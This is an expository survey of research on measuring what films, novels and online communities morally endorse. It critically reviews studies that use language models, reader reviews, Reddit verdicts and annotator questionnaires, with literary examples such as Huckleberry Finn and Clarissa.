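A clustering program grouped the reasons for shame into 24 themes and the reasons for pride into 15, and the researchers named the themes. The table shows some of the larger contrasts as shares calculated from the researchers' counts.

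| Theme | Bollywood (per cent) | Hollywood (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Shame: inappropriate sexual behaviour | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| Shame: gender roles | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Shame: lack of accountability | 10.9 | 15.7 |
| Shame: poverty | 5.4 | 9.1 |
| Pride: a son's achievements | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Pride: duty | 14.7 | 25.4 |

Explicit talk of shame was more than four times as common in the Bollywood films as in the Hollywood films. Bollywood characters more often directed it at other people, while Hollywood characters spoke more about their own shame and about the past. In both industries, characters shamed women mainly over sexual conduct and men over incompetence. Rai and colleagues thought the differences matched what psychologists already believed about collectivist India and individualist America. That is reassuring, but they named the themes knowing those beliefs, and the Hindi films' subtitles were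 translated.

The table includes poverty as a reason for shame, although being poor is a misfortune. Other reasons in the collection include being humiliated in public and being forced into marriage. Shame therefore points to a cause better than general sentiment does, but the cause may be something that happened to the person rather than something they did.

### When the film disagrees with the person doing the shaming

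In one of the Bollywood passages, a family cannot bear the thought of begging others to marry their daughters. Someone says that the girls will not be left alive, so the family will not be shamed. Someone else, apparently, objects that nobody may destroy a life given by God. Rai and colleagues record the passage's lesson as "Not able to marry off their daughters evokes shame".

That accurately describes what the first speaker feels but leaves out the objection. A film that condemned the killing of baby girls might well contain this exact exchange. The passage was also one of the two worked examples given to GPT-4 before the other Bollywood passages about shame, so it gave the model a pattern of reporting the expectation and leaving out the objection.

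A scene of shaming is good evidence that the film-makers expected their audience to recognize a norm, but much weaker evidence that the film or the audience supports it. If Indian directors began making more films against dowries, their films would presumably contain more shaming over dowries, and a count like this one would make the norm appear to grow stronger while they were attacking it.

Rai and colleagues say that the norms they found reflect the beliefs of the films' target audience. They also warn against stereotyping cultures on the basis of films and against training models on such norms without scrutiny. The claim is harder to defend than the warning, because supporting it would require recording whether each film sides with the person doing the shaming, for instance by noting whether the target accepts the rebuke and whether later scenes vindicate the target. Five lines of subtitles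 rarely contain that information. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) provides more context by having GPT-4 and annotators from several countries list the norms that whole film plots bring to mind. But a plot can bring a norm to mind by portraying it critically, so the instructions would still need to ask which side the film takes.

*Huckleberry Finn* has both kinds of shame. In chapter 31, Huck imagines the whole town hearing that he helped a slave to freedom, and says he would be ready to lick people's boots "for shame". A program following Rai and colleagues' steps would find the keyword, name Huck as the person ashamed, and give the reason as helping a slave escape. Each answer would be correct, but together they would describe the town's morality, which the novel is usually thought to oppose.

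In chapter 15, after Jim and Huck lose each other in the fog, Huck tricks Jim into believing he dreamed their separation. When Jim realizes the truth, he says that people who make their friends ashamed are trash. Huck apologizes and never regrets apologizing. The novel clearly endorses Jim's rebuke, and "don't make a fool of a friend who was worried about you" would be a fair summary of the moral.

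Jim, whom Huck has wronged and whose affection for him the reader has just seen, does the shaming in chapter 15, while in chapter 31 it comes from a crowd of neighbours who are not present. Readers are likely to side with Jim both times, partly because they like him.

### How liking affects moral judgment

Affective disposition theory explains how that liking forms. The psychologist Dolf Zillmann and his colleagues developed it from the 1970s onwards. According to the theory, audiences constantly approve or disapprove of what characters do, and come to like or dislike them accordingly. They then hope that good things will happen to the characters they like and bad things to those they dislike, and enjoy the story more when this happens. In a 1977 experiment by Zillmann and Joanne Cantor, children watched a film in which something good or bad happened to a boy who had been either kind or nasty.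 They tended to share the kind boy's feelings, but not the nasty boy's.

Arthur Raney argued in *Expanding Disposition Theory* (2004) that liking a character often comes before moral approval and shapes it. Viewers know from similar stories who the hero will be, and may like him before he has done anything to deserve it. They then give him moral latitude, excusing conduct they would condemn in a villain. Character valence is therefore weaker evidence of what a story approves of than it would be if liking always came from moral judgments of what a character had done.

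Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers rate acts from −5 to +5 and rate a stranger's lie −2. If each point of liking adds half a point to the rating, readers who like the liar by 4 points rate the same lie 0. This leniency may keep them liking the liar enough to excuse the next lie.

A favourable portrayal of a character is better evidence that the story approves of the acts that earned it than of later ones. Screenwriters sometimes have a hero do something kind early on, such as rescuing a cat, so that the audience will still like him when he behaves worse. The film probably approves of the rescue, but the audience's continuing affection is weak evidence about whether it approves of the robbery he commits an hour later. Huck Finn lies to nearly everyone he meets on the river, and readers who love him rarely mind. They may tolerate particular lies because of their purpose, such as protecting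 Jim, or just because they are fond of Huck.

To test whether readers excuse a lie because they like the character who tells it, an experimenter could give the same lie, with the same purpose and result, to a character they dislike. A harsher verdict would show that liking had affected their judgment, but the novel may be written to encourage that leniency. Devereaux's reading of *The Reader* illustrates how a story can use sympathy to excuse a person without approving of what she did. A valence score would be high whether the story approved of the act or only excused the person.

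## What readers and communities say

An ending, a narrator's comment or a sympathetic portrait is evidence of what a text approves of. To find out whether a community approves of the same acts, researchers need to know how its members react to them. They used to read letters and newspaper reviews or question small groups of students. Readers now publish millions of opinions on review sites, in reading apps and on forums, and researchers have written programs to collect them.

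Readers' opinions of a story are direct evidence of what their community approves of. They are also some evidence of what the author approves of, because the way a text presents an act partly shapes what readers think of it. But a reader who calls a character cruel may mean that the novel presents him as cruel or that she thinks he is, and few reviewers say which.

### What reviewers think of a character

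In *An Automated Pipeline for Character and Relationship Extraction*, Shahsavari, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues (2020) used reader reviews from the website Goodreads to reconstruct what readers remember of four novels: *Frankenstein*, *The Hobbit*, *Of Mice and Men* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*. They downloaded 3,000 reviews of each, the most the site allowed, and kept about 2,900 after removing spam, reviews in other languages and reviews too short to use.

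Their program first broke sentences into statements of who did what to whom. It then grouped names for the same character, putting "Bilbo", "Baggins" and "burglar" together because reviewers described them as doing the same things to the same people. Finally, it grouped phrases with similar meanings, so that "made" and "assembled" both counted as Frankenstein creating the monster, while "hates" and "abandon" counted as Frankenstein rejecting it.

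The result was a network of characters and relationships for each novel, which the researchers compared with one that literary experts had drawn up from SparkNotes, a series of online study guides. On average the program recovered more than 80 per cent of the important relationships. This comparison tests whether the reviewers and the program together got the plot right. It doesn't test opinions, such as whether Frankenstein is a good man, because a study guide can't supply a correct answer to compare them with.

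In *Modeling Social Readers*, Holur, Shahsavari and colleagues (2021) added *Animal Farm* and turned to readers' opinions of characters. Their program looked for sentences about what a character is like and extracted the descriptions, such as "humble" and "a good leader" from "Snowball was humble and a good leader". It used BERT to give each phrase a vector, clustered phrases with similar vectors, and discarded clusters with too many stray words. It then scored how similar the clusters were, from −2 for opposites to 2 for the same meaning.

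Readers described some characters in opposite ways. One cluster of phrases about Bilbo includes "timid not" and "reluctant", while in another he is charming and clever. Victor Frankenstein is "instinctively good" in one cluster and a "selfish brat" or "real monster" in others. Holur and colleagues point out that such contrasts can come from readers who disagree or from a character with several sides. Half the readers might admire Frankenstein and half despise him, or all of them might think him gifted and selfish. The clusters alone cannot show which is the case, because the program pools everyone's phrases. Recording who wrote each phrase would make it possible to tell.

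Another of Bilbo's clusters consists of the words "thief" and "burglar". A program that counted these as moral criticism would be wrong, because the dwarves hire Bilbo as their burglar and reviewers are mostly naming his job. BERT's associations can also cause errors. It rated "responsible", a cluster about Frankenstein, as nearly the opposite of "lawyer", a cluster about Atticus Finch in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The researchers suggest that reviewers may dislike lawyers, that BERT may be biased, or both. Bias in BERT seems the more likely explanation, since reviewers of this novel call its lawyer "a man of integrity".

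Much of the praise has little to do with conduct. The favourable cluster for Bilbo lists 30 phrases, including "cute", "enjoyable", "quite engaging" and "a fantastic lead character". Only about three ("an exemplary character", "respectable" and "a peaceful") could express approval of his behaviour. Reviewers are telling other people whether a book is worth reading, so they can call a murderer a fantastic lead character without approving of him. Holur and colleagues had five people check their program's work, but the accuracy they report, between 76 and 96 per cent depending on the novel, is for the order of events in the plot.

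### Opinions formed before the ending

Most reviewers have finished the book, so their opinion of an early act may depend on how it turned out. Readers who write notes in an app as they read give their opinion at a known point in the story. *Personality Understanding of Fictional Characters during Book Reading* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses public notes that Chinese readers attached to passages in translations of 33 classic novels. The researchers kept short notes containing a person's name and a word for a personality trait, such as "gentle" or "insincere". Human annotators then confirmed that the note attributed the trait to that character. This produced about 25,000 labels for the PersoNet dataset, and a classifier trained on them added about as many again.

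Two people who knew the books well checked 431 of the readers' notes. They judged 89.1 per cent accurate and 1.2 per cent wrong. The other 9.7 per cent fitted the passage, but later events in the book might overturn them, as when an author deliberately misleads readers about a character. Each book had only one checker, so the figures don't show how often two well-informed readers would disagree.

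The notes record how readers' opinions of characters change over the course of a novel. In *The Count of Monte Cristo*, readers mostly like the young nobleman Albert until, about four-fifths of the way through, he recklessly challenges the hero, Dantès, to a duel. Their opinion recovers once Albert learns that his father had wronged Dantès and calls the duel off. In *Notre-Dame de Paris*, readers' opinion of the priest Claude Frollo falls steadily as his obsession with Esmeralda turns him from a pious scholar into an evil man. Someone who reviewed *The Count of Monte Cristo* after finishing it might mention only that Albert is brave and decent, and leave out their earlier disapproval of his challenge.

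Readers' notes draw on more than the passage beside them. In a test with five possible traits, people who had read the novel picked the trait that matched the note 68 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 per cent for people who saw only the passage. A program that paired each note with only the nearby text would therefore get the reasons for many opinions wrong.

PersoNet is less suitable for measuring how widely readers share an opinion. Yu and colleagues grouped notes on nearly the same spot and kept each trait only once, so fifty people who called Albert imprudent at the same point in a book count the same as one. That makes sense for training a program to recognize traits, but it discards how many readers agreed, which is what a study of communal endorsement needs most. Many of the traits, such as "intelligent" and "humorous", also aren't moral ones. The books are famous, so some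 readers probably knew the ending before they started.

### Verdicts on conduct

Members of the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole judge conduct directly. Someone posts a first-person account of a conflict, such as a quarrel over a wedding invitation, and asks whether they were in the wrong. Commenters begin their replies with one of five labels: the poster is at fault, the poster is not at fault, everyone is at fault, no one is at fault, or there is too little information to judge. After 18 hours, the post receives the label of its top comments.

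The community's verdict still depends on the storyteller. The person who posts is both a character in the conflict and its narrator, and usually hopes to be found innocent. In *Author as Character and Narrator* (2023), Giorgi, Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the two roles. They took 38,060 posts of at least 500 words, of which 76.5 per cent had the verdict "not at fault" and 23.5 per cent "at fault". For the character, they measured traits such as age and gender, as well as how much control the writer had over events in sentences with the writer as subject or object. For the narrator, they measured the wording of the whole post.

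| Role of the writer | More common in "not at fault" posts | More common in "at fault" posts |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Younger or female writer; more power over others and more control over oneself | Older or male writer; more positive mood in sentences about the writer |
| Narrator | "I", family members, concrete words, fear | "We", words for thinking and hedging, disgust, surprise |

All these differences are small. One of the largest is in the use of "my", with a Cohen's d of 0.27 (the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups). If the measurements followed bell curves, a random "not at fault" post would use "my" more than a random "at fault" post about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

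Some of the differences may also have nothing to do with how voters judge. The word most typical of "at fault" posts is "edit", which Reddit users add when they change a post, often to defend themselves against critics. In those cases the criticism caused the wording. Words such as "mom" and "girlfriend" probably reflect what the quarrel was about. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that vague, opinionated narrators put readers off, but they admit that much of their interpretation is conjecture. Each post describes a different act in a different way, so a correlation can't show whether the act or the description moved the voters. To find out, someone would have to describe the same act in different ways, as researchers have since done with altered forum posts given to language models.

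The researchers left out posts where the forum blamed everyone or no one, so the data contain no official verdict of shared blame. They describe the final label as a majority vote in one place and as the label of the top comments in another. The two can differ, because a comment may rise to the top for being early or funny.

### Speaking for a community

Most communities don't vote on stories, so a researcher might ask a language model to predict their reactions, as Mire, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) do in *Social Story Frames*. The paper distinguishes ten kinds of response, including what readers think the author wants, how they judge the characters, what moral they draw and whether they agree with the author. For example, if someone in a forum for cheap home projects describes coming home to a ruined garden, the system might predict that readers will see the writer as upset and expect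 a question about rebuilding on a small budget.

The researchers gave GPT-4o each story, the conversation before it, and a summary of the community's purpose and rules. GPT-4o generated up to three likely reactions of each kind. The researchers trained a smaller model to imitate these reactions, and applied their method to 6,140 stories from Reddit.

Including the community is an improvement for anyone studying what communities endorse. If a story is about walking out of a job without notice, small-business owners might call the writer irresponsible, while people in a forum for unhappy employees might cheer. A system that attributed the same reaction to both groups would be describing the model's verdict or that of an average reader.

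To test the predictions, Mire and colleagues described the community to a representative sample of American adults and asked how likely its members were to react as predicted. Across the two models, raters considered at least 94 per cent of the reactions plausible and at least 78 per cent very or somewhat likely. But the raters were not members, because, the researchers explain, surveying more than fifty communities would have been too expensive. The figures therefore show how well the models' predictions match outsiders' impressions, and both could reflect the same stereotype. Plausibility is also a weak standard, since it may be plausible both that readers will admire someone and that they will think him a fool. Comparing the predictions with members' actual replies would be a stricter test.

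A second model sorted the predicted reactions into categories. It scored 0.99 out of 1 on judgments of character and 0.65 on morals. The 0.99 measures only whether the model can recognize "readers will think her brave" as a favourable judgment, not whether readers do think her brave. Morals were harder because the model had to assign them to broad values, such as openness to change.

Mire and colleagues expect their system to do worse in polarized communities, where there may be no typical reaction to predict. They also removed very hostile material, which may make the predicted judgments too favourable. Both limits matter most for controversial acts, where a single prediction could hide that half the community disagrees.

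### Who reviews, and whose opinion it is

Readers' published opinions save outsiders from guessing what readers think, but the readers who publish them are unusual. When the Goodreads researchers collected their data, *The Hobbit* had more than 2.5 million ratings and 44,831 reviews, so fewer than 2% of the people who rated it had reviewed it. The study used 2,897 of those reviews, roughly one for every 860 ratings. These numbers exclude people who read the book without visiting Goodreads.

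A small sample does no harm if the people in it resemble other readers, but often they don't, because strong feelings make people write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of a novel's 1,000 readers disapprove of its hero. If 30 per cent of them write a review, but only 10 per cent of the others do, there will be 60 disapproving reviews and 80 others. About 43 per cent of the reviews will be disapproving, although only 20 per cent of readers disapprove. Collecting more reviews in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. Yu and colleagues noticed a similar tendency in the reading notes, where only 23 per cent of the traits were neutral, and thought that readers were more likely to write when they felt strongly.

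Reviewers also borrow opinions. Shahsavari and colleagues acknowledge that earlier reviews, study guides and films influence what people write, and Holur and colleagues add that some teachers set Goodreads reviews as homework. This weakens the comparison with SparkNotes. If students took their plot summaries from the guide, the reviews match it partly because they copied it. Many reviewers also apparently share the mistaken belief that Bilbo kills the dragon Smaug, although in the book an archer called Bard does.

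Early votes can influence later ones. In a 2013 experiment on a social news site, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen new comments a single favourable vote. Those comments ended up with scores 25 per cent higher on average than comments left alone. If forum verdicts work the same way, 500 people agreeing with the top comment are much weaker evidence than 500 people who each judged the story before seeing anyone else's answer.

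Finally, readers judge by the standards of their own time and place. The Goodreads reviews of *Frankenstein* date from two centuries after its publication in 1818, and the notes on *Notre-Dame de Paris* come from Chinese app users rather than the Parisians Victor Hugo wrote for. Both are good evidence of what those readers think. Learning what the original audience approved of would require diaries, letters and reviews from the period, which mostly come from educated people with time to write.

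### A villain whom readers loved

Readers' sympathies alarmed Samuel Richardson when he published *Clarissa* in instalments in 1747 and 1748. In the novel, Lovelace, a charming aristocrat, tricks Clarissa into running away with him, and later drugs and rapes her. She dies, and her cousin kills Lovelace in a duel. Richardson wrote in the preface that he wanted to warn young women against the idea that a reformed rake makes the best husband.

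Many readers of Samuel Richardson's *Clarissa* wanted Clarissa to marry Lovelace. Lady Bradshaigh wrote to Richardson under a false name in 1748, before the last volumes appeared, to beg for a happy ending, and admitted, "I cannot help being fond of Lovelace." Richardson refused to change the ending. In later editions he added footnotes and other material that drew attention to Lovelace's cruelty, so that readers would find him harder to excuse.

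Lady Bradshaigh liked Lovelace and hoped he would reform, but she understood that the novel condemned him and seems to have shared that judgment. She asked Richardson why he had made Lovelace so wicked and yet so agreeable. A program that mined letters like hers for opinions of Lovelace would find affection, and might mistake it for approval of his conduct.

Other gaps between readers and a text have different causes. Readers may misunderstand what the text approves of, as when someone takes a satire literally. They may understand it and disagree, perhaps because their community's values have changed since the author's time. Or the author may have failed to write the book he intended, and the readers may be right about the text where he is wrong. A count of favourable and unfavourable reviews cannot distinguish these explanations. It would help to ask each reader whether the book approves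 of a particular act and whether they approve of it themselves. Readers who misunderstood the book would get the first answer wrong, while readers who rejected its values would give different answers to the two questions.

When readers all condemn an act that a novel plainly celebrates, they can't simply be repeating the novel, so their condemnation is good evidence of their own values. When they agree with the novel, it is harder to tell how much of their opinion came from the book.

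### Readers who object to Huck

Readers have objected to *Huckleberry Finn* since its publication, but for different reasons. In 1885 the public library committee in Concord, Massachusetts, removed the book from its shelves. One member thought it "more suited to the slums than to intelligent, respectable people". The committee objected to coarse language and low behaviour, not to the freeing of a slave. In 1982 John Wallace, an administrator at a Virginia school named after Mark Twain, called the novel racist trash and campaigned against its use in classrooms. He objected to its racial slurs, its portrayal of Jim, and the humiliation of black pupils who had to read it aloud.

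Neither Wallace nor the Concord committee objected to Huck's decision to tear up the letter. A program that checked only whether readers liked the book would group them together, although they had almost nothing in common.

In a 1996 essay for *Harper's*, the novelist Jane Smiley argued that neither Huck nor Twain takes Jim's wish for freedom seriously, and that *Huckleberry Finn* gives Huck too much credit for feeling affection for Jim when he does so little about it. She accepts the usual account of what the novel approves of, but thinks the approval is too strong. Someone labelling her essay would need to record that she thinks helping Jim is right and that Huck's change of heart is overpraised.

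Online reviews would probably give a simpler picture. American schools have assigned *Huckleberry Finn* for generations, and students learn from teachers and study guides that chapter 31 is the moral climax. Thousands of reviews praising Huck's decision might therefore contain far fewer independent opinions. A note written by a first-time reader after Huck writes the letter, but before he tears it up, would be better evidence of what that reader hoped he would do.

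## Moral ratings of characters

Online reviewers choose which parts of a book to discuss. Researchers can get more comparable opinions by giving people or language models a story and the same set of questions about a character. But many questionnaires have no question about whether the story approves of what the character did, which makes the answers less useful.

### A questionnaire for folktales

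*Probing Narrative Morals* (Mitran, Wu and Piper, 2025) bases its questionnaire on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Fifteen of the 16 items begin "In this story, are the character's actions" and end with a phrase such as "showing care for others?" or "involving cheating or lying?". The reader answers each from 1 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). For the remaining item, the reader rates how the story portrays the character, from 1 (villain) to 5 (hero).

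Because portrayal has its own scale, the questionnaire can record that a story celebrates someone who does harm. In "Jack and the Beanstalk", for example, Jack could score 5 for causing harm and 5 for portrayal. CharMoral's labels, which mark each action as "moral" or "immoral", can't record this. But the portrayal score describes Jack as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the tale approves of his stealing the harp, killing the giant, or both.

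To test the questionnaire, five North American undergraduates with training in literary studies rated the main characters of 50 folktales. The researchers report results for 735 questions about actions, or 15 for each of 49 tales, so one tale seems to be missing. The students' agreement was moderate, with an alpha of 0.44. Five language models answered the same questions, and the researchers used rank correlation to compare the models' scores with the students' averages.

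The table shows the two best models. Its last column estimates how well a sixth student would have matched the average of the other five.

| Rank correlation | Average pair of students | GPT-4o with students' average | Gemma2 with students' average | Estimate for a sixth student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrayal | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Fairness | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Care | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
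| Loyalty | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Purity | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Authority | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

GPT-4o did very well on portrayal and poorly on authority and purity, the two foundations on which the students also agreed least. Mitran and colleagues suggest that these foundations depend more on the customs of a particular culture.

On everything except authority and purity, GPT-4o's ratings correlated more strongly with the average of five students' ratings than two students' ratings did with each other. This comparison favours the model, because averaging cancels out many of the personal quirks and careless answers in each student's ratings. When two students are compared, the quirks and careless answers of both lower the correlation.

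The size of this advantage can be estimated. If any two students correlate at *r*, and a sixth student is just like the others, the sixth student's expected correlation with the average of the five is:

*r* × √(5 ÷ (1 + 4*r*))

For portrayal, the formula raises 0.70 to 0.80, so GPT-4o's 0.83 is about what one more student would achieve. For authority, it raises 0.41 to 0.56, far above GPT-4o's 0.32. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, and with about 50 tales, small differences mean little. Comparing each student with the average of the other four would be a more direct test.

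Mitran and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's score was within one point of at least one student's on 97 per cent of questions. This test is very easy to pass. For the heroine of the tale "What You Shall Give Me?", the students' portrayal scores ranged from 2 to 4, so every score on the 1-to-5 scale would have passed.

### Seeing too much morality

The models also found more moral content than the students did. The students gave mostly low scores, because only a few of the questions mattered to any one tale. GPT-4o's scores were 0.35 points higher on average, and Gemma2's were 0.94 higher. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, because adding a point to every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

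For their later analysis, the researchers subtracted GPT-4o's average excess for each foundation from its scores. This corrects the averages but not the errors on individual characters. In "What You Shall Give Me?", a spoiled princess takes everything her parents own and banishes them, then learns compassion while working for a fairy. The model gave her 5 for betrayal, while the students' average was 2.2, so subtracting a fraction of a point would leave most of the gap. It gave her 1 for disrespecting authority, while the students' average was 3.2, so subtracting would widen the gap.

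The researchers think the model may have focused on the banishment and the students on the princess's later reform. Nobody can check this from the answers, because the prompt told the model to give only a number. A single portrayal score also hides the change in her character. The tale probably disapproves of how she treats her parents at the start and approves of the gifts she makes for them at the end.

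### Kings, fathers and word lists

Mitran and colleagues then used GPT-4o to rate the main characters of 2,697 folktales from 55 countries. Earlier researchers had looked for moral foundations in folktales by counting words from a list, and the words they found most often for authority included "father", "emperor" and "servant". Such characters are common in folktales, whatever the tales teach about obedience. A tale in which a servant outwits a foolish emperor would score high on authority because it contains those words, although it might encourage disrespect. The questionnaire avoids this problem because its questions are about what the character does.

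The word counts had also suggested that folktales teach mainly through good examples. In the new ratings, 54.6 per cent of main characters scored 4 or 5 for portrayal, and 26 per cent scored a neutral 3. But the researchers found no statistically significant tendency towards positive content across the five foundations. They conclude that folktales balance good and bad conduct. That claim is stronger than the test supports, because a comparison of only five foundations could easily miss a real tendency.

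Characters who scored high on the virtues usually scored high on favourable portrayal too (a correlation of 0.68). This may be because folktales tend to portray good people favourably. But GPT-4o gave both scores, so its general impression of a character could have influenced all its answers. If so, the questionnaire would be poor at finding the cases it was designed to allow for, such as a harmful act that the story presents as admirable.

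The regional results need similar caution. African and Oceanic tales scored higher on several of the vices, but the collection has only 76 African tales and 78 from Oceania, all in English. The researchers checked the ratings only against those of North American students. The people who told a tale may not have seen disrespect for authority where a student in Montreal does.

### Labelling individual acts

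Mitran and colleagues recommend that future questionnaires tie each judgment to a specific action. *LLM_annotate* (Rosenbusch, 2026) describes software that already works this way. It splits a book or script into sections, and a language model lists what each character does and what trait each action shows. Researchers studying a particular trait have to define it and give examples of behaviour that does and doesn't show it.

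Rosenbusch tried the program on the script of *The Simpsons Movie* and judged 95 of 100 randomly chosen labels correct. He was the only judge, and he didn't count actions that the program had missed. The number of actions it finds depends heavily on section length. It made 1,981 annotations for *Pride and Prejudice* when it processed about two pages at a time, but only 578 when it processed whole chapters.

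Short sections make small acts easier to notice but harder to understand. In one of Rosenbusch's examples, a boy deliberately loses a game of chess to his little brother. This shows kindness, but a program might label it as lack of skill if the section doesn't show that the loss was deliberate. Characters may also use false names. At the Phelps farm, Huck pretends to be Tom Sawyer and Tom pretends to be his own half-brother Sid, so a program could easily credit one boy with the other's acts. The software suggests which names belong to the same character, and a person can correct its suggestions.

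### The rule behind the act

Researchers can also ask what rule an act follows or breaks. Many use the format of *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), a collection of 292,000 "rules of thumb". Each rule combines an action with a judgment of it, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

*Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* collected rules of this kind from Wikipedia plot summaries of 80 films, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States. Three annotators with ties to the film's country wrote three to five rules for each film. GPT-4o wrote five rules for each film without being given a cultural background, and five more as someone from the film's country. Another 56 annotators then rated how accurately the rules described their own culture's norms.

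GPT-4o's rules averaged at least 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy in every country. They did as well as the human rules for India and Iran, 0.1 points better for the United States, and 0.2 points worse for China. The difference for China was statistically significant. The researchers call the American difference non-significant, but the p-value they give, 0.003, would normally count as significant. GPT-4o's rules were also less specific to each culture. A generic rule can be accurate almost anywhere, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of cultural knowledge.

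The researchers also asked GPT-4o to predict how people from each country would rate particular rules. Chinese annotators moderately agreed that it is bad to work all the time, but the model predicted that Chinese people would mostly disagree. A researcher who used the model's predictions instead of asking Chinese readers would have recorded a stereotype as their view.

These rules don't show what the films approve of, because the instructions asked for rules that people in the annotators' culture would accept. The prompt for GPT-4o included, as a bad example, a rule that depended on its original story. Separating rules from their stories makes them easier to reuse, but it removes the context needed to tell whether a film supports a rule or attacks it.

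### Norms in fifteen seconds of television

*VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15-second clips from eight television shows, including *Friends*, *The Office* and the Chinese sitcom *Home with Kids*. Google's Gemini model proposed a norm for each clip, labeled it as followed or broken, and listed evidence from the speech and body language. Three annotators from the relevant culture then corrected its answers. This produced 1,011 items, 511 American and 500 Chinese.

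The annotators changed between 18 and 26 per cent of Gemini's entries for each American show and between 42 and 53 per cent for each Chinese one. Even after these corrections, all three annotators agreed on 54 per cent of the American items and only 14 per cent of the Chinese ones. The researchers acknowledge that starting from Gemini's suggestions may have influenced the annotators. Some of their agreement may come from accepting the same suggestion.

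To test other models, Varimalla and colleagues kept the 542 items on which the annotators agreed, after two more people had settled some of the disputes. Seven models had to decide whether the behaviour followed or broke a given norm, and were scored on the average of their F1 scores for the two answers. The best scored 71.5 on the American clips and 64.9 on the Chinese ones. A program that always answered "followed" would score about 39 and 45, and one model, LLaVA-Next-Video, scored almost exactly that.

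The labels record whether behaviour follows a culture's norms, not whether the show approves of it. The researchers included comedies because their characters often break norms for laughs. When the boss in *The Office* insults an employee, "broken" is the correct label whether the show is mocking the boss, the employee or the rule, and fifteen seconds of footage will seldom be enough to tell which.

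A more useful design would ask separately about the broken norm and how other characters respond to it. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) describes such a test, using 30 short stories that also exist as four-panel comic strips. Each story has versions in which a character follows a norm, with or without praise, and versions in which a character breaks it and gets gentle advice, a scolding or no response. Models answer separate questions about the norm, the violation and the response. The answers would still show only what the other characters think, which may differ from what the story approves of.

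### Embarrassment as a sign of a broken norm

Neuman, Cohen and Yin (2023), in *Identifying social norm violation in movie plots*, looked for broken norms by searching film plots for embarrassment. They collected 6,806 embarrassing situations, each with a norm that might have been broken, and gave 3,059 plots an average embarrassment score. They used zero-shot classification, in which a language model estimates how well a label fits a text without having seen labelled examples of the task.

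Neuman and Cohen (2023), in *AI for identifying social norm violation*, justify this approach on the grounds that there are countless norms, but people who break them tend to feel one of a few emotions, such as shame, guilt or embarrassment. In a small test on 25 everyday scenarios, the classifier's top choice out of five emotions matched people's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance.

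Their larger test used thousands of short accounts of people's experiences. The researchers labeled every account of guilt, shame or embarrassment as a broken norm, and every account of pride or gratitude as a norm followed. The classifier separated the two groups well on most of the ten kinds of norm they measured, such as politeness and loyalty. But because the labels were based on the emotions, this result mainly shows that the classifier could tell unpleasant social emotions from pleasant ones.

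Embarrassment, like shame, is an unreliable sign of wrongdoing. One man in the data was humiliated because he lost a fight, which isn't a moral failing. The researchers had GPT-3 complete the sentence "The social norm that I violated is", so it would name a norm even if the man had done nothing wrong. Relying on embarrassment is also likely to miss violations by shameless characters. The hero of *Borat*, one of the two comedies in the title of the film study, breaks norms constantly, but the people around him show most of the embarrassment.

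### The same verdict for different reasons

Two judges can give an act the same label and still disagree about what matters. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and seven language models for verdicts and reasons on 500 short moral scenarios, with three people judging each scenario. The best three models matched the majority verdict in 88 to 89 per cent of cases.

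In one scenario, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and gets the answer, "No because I stole this car." Every person and model rejected the excuse. Two of the three people rejected it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models rejected it as morally wrong. Across the scenarios about excuses, people chose "irrelevant" more often than any other reason, but the models chose "morally wrong" more than half the time.

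The difference would matter if the driver had said, "No, because my car is red". Someone who had rejected the first excuse as irrelevant would reject this one too, but someone who had rejected the first only because stealing is wrong would have no reason to object.

For everyday wrongdoing, judges could choose several principles, such as harm or honesty. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both judges chose by the number that either chose. The overlap between people and models averaged 0.35, not far below the 0.42 between one person and another, so most of the mismatch reflects how much people vary. The three leading models overlapped far more with each other, at 0.69, so using several of them as judges would not reproduce the variety of human reasons.

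The study has important limits. All five annotators had a broadly Central European background, and the scenarios were isolated situations rather than stories. A model's stated reason may also differ from what produced its verdict.

Still, the results support collecting reasons along with moral labels. If an annotator marks Huck's decision to help Jim as "right", the label alone doesn't show whether the annotator relied on their own dislike of slavery or on something in the chapter. Asking annotators to point to the passages behind their answers would help show which.

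### Three instructions for an annotator

An annotator needs to know which of these questions to answer:

1. Is the act wrong?
2. Does the story treat it as wrong?
3. Would the story's original audience have thought it wrong?

The first question is about the annotator's own verdict. The second is about what the author endorses, so the annotator usually needs to read the whole story. The third is about what the community endorses, and answering it may require historical knowledge that most annotators don't have.

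| Study | What annotators or models had to decide | Closest instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mitran and colleagues, items on actions | What kind of conduct the character shows | None exactly, though words such as "cruelty" invite the judge's own verdict |
| Mitran and colleagues, portrayal | How favourably the story presents the character | The second, but about a person instead of an act |
| *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* | Which rules the plot brings to mind that people in the annotator's culture accept | The third, but about people today |
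| Varimalla and colleagues | Whether behaviour follows a norm of the culture | The third, but about people today |
| Neuman and colleagues | Which situations are embarrassing, and what norm they might break | None |
| Machidon and colleagues | Whether an act, excuse or expectation is acceptable, among other moral judgments | The first |

None of these studies examined whether a story treats a particular act as wrong. The portrayal item comes closest, and GPT-4o matched the students best on it. This result is encouraging, but recognizing a hero is easier than working out which of the hero's acts a story approves of.

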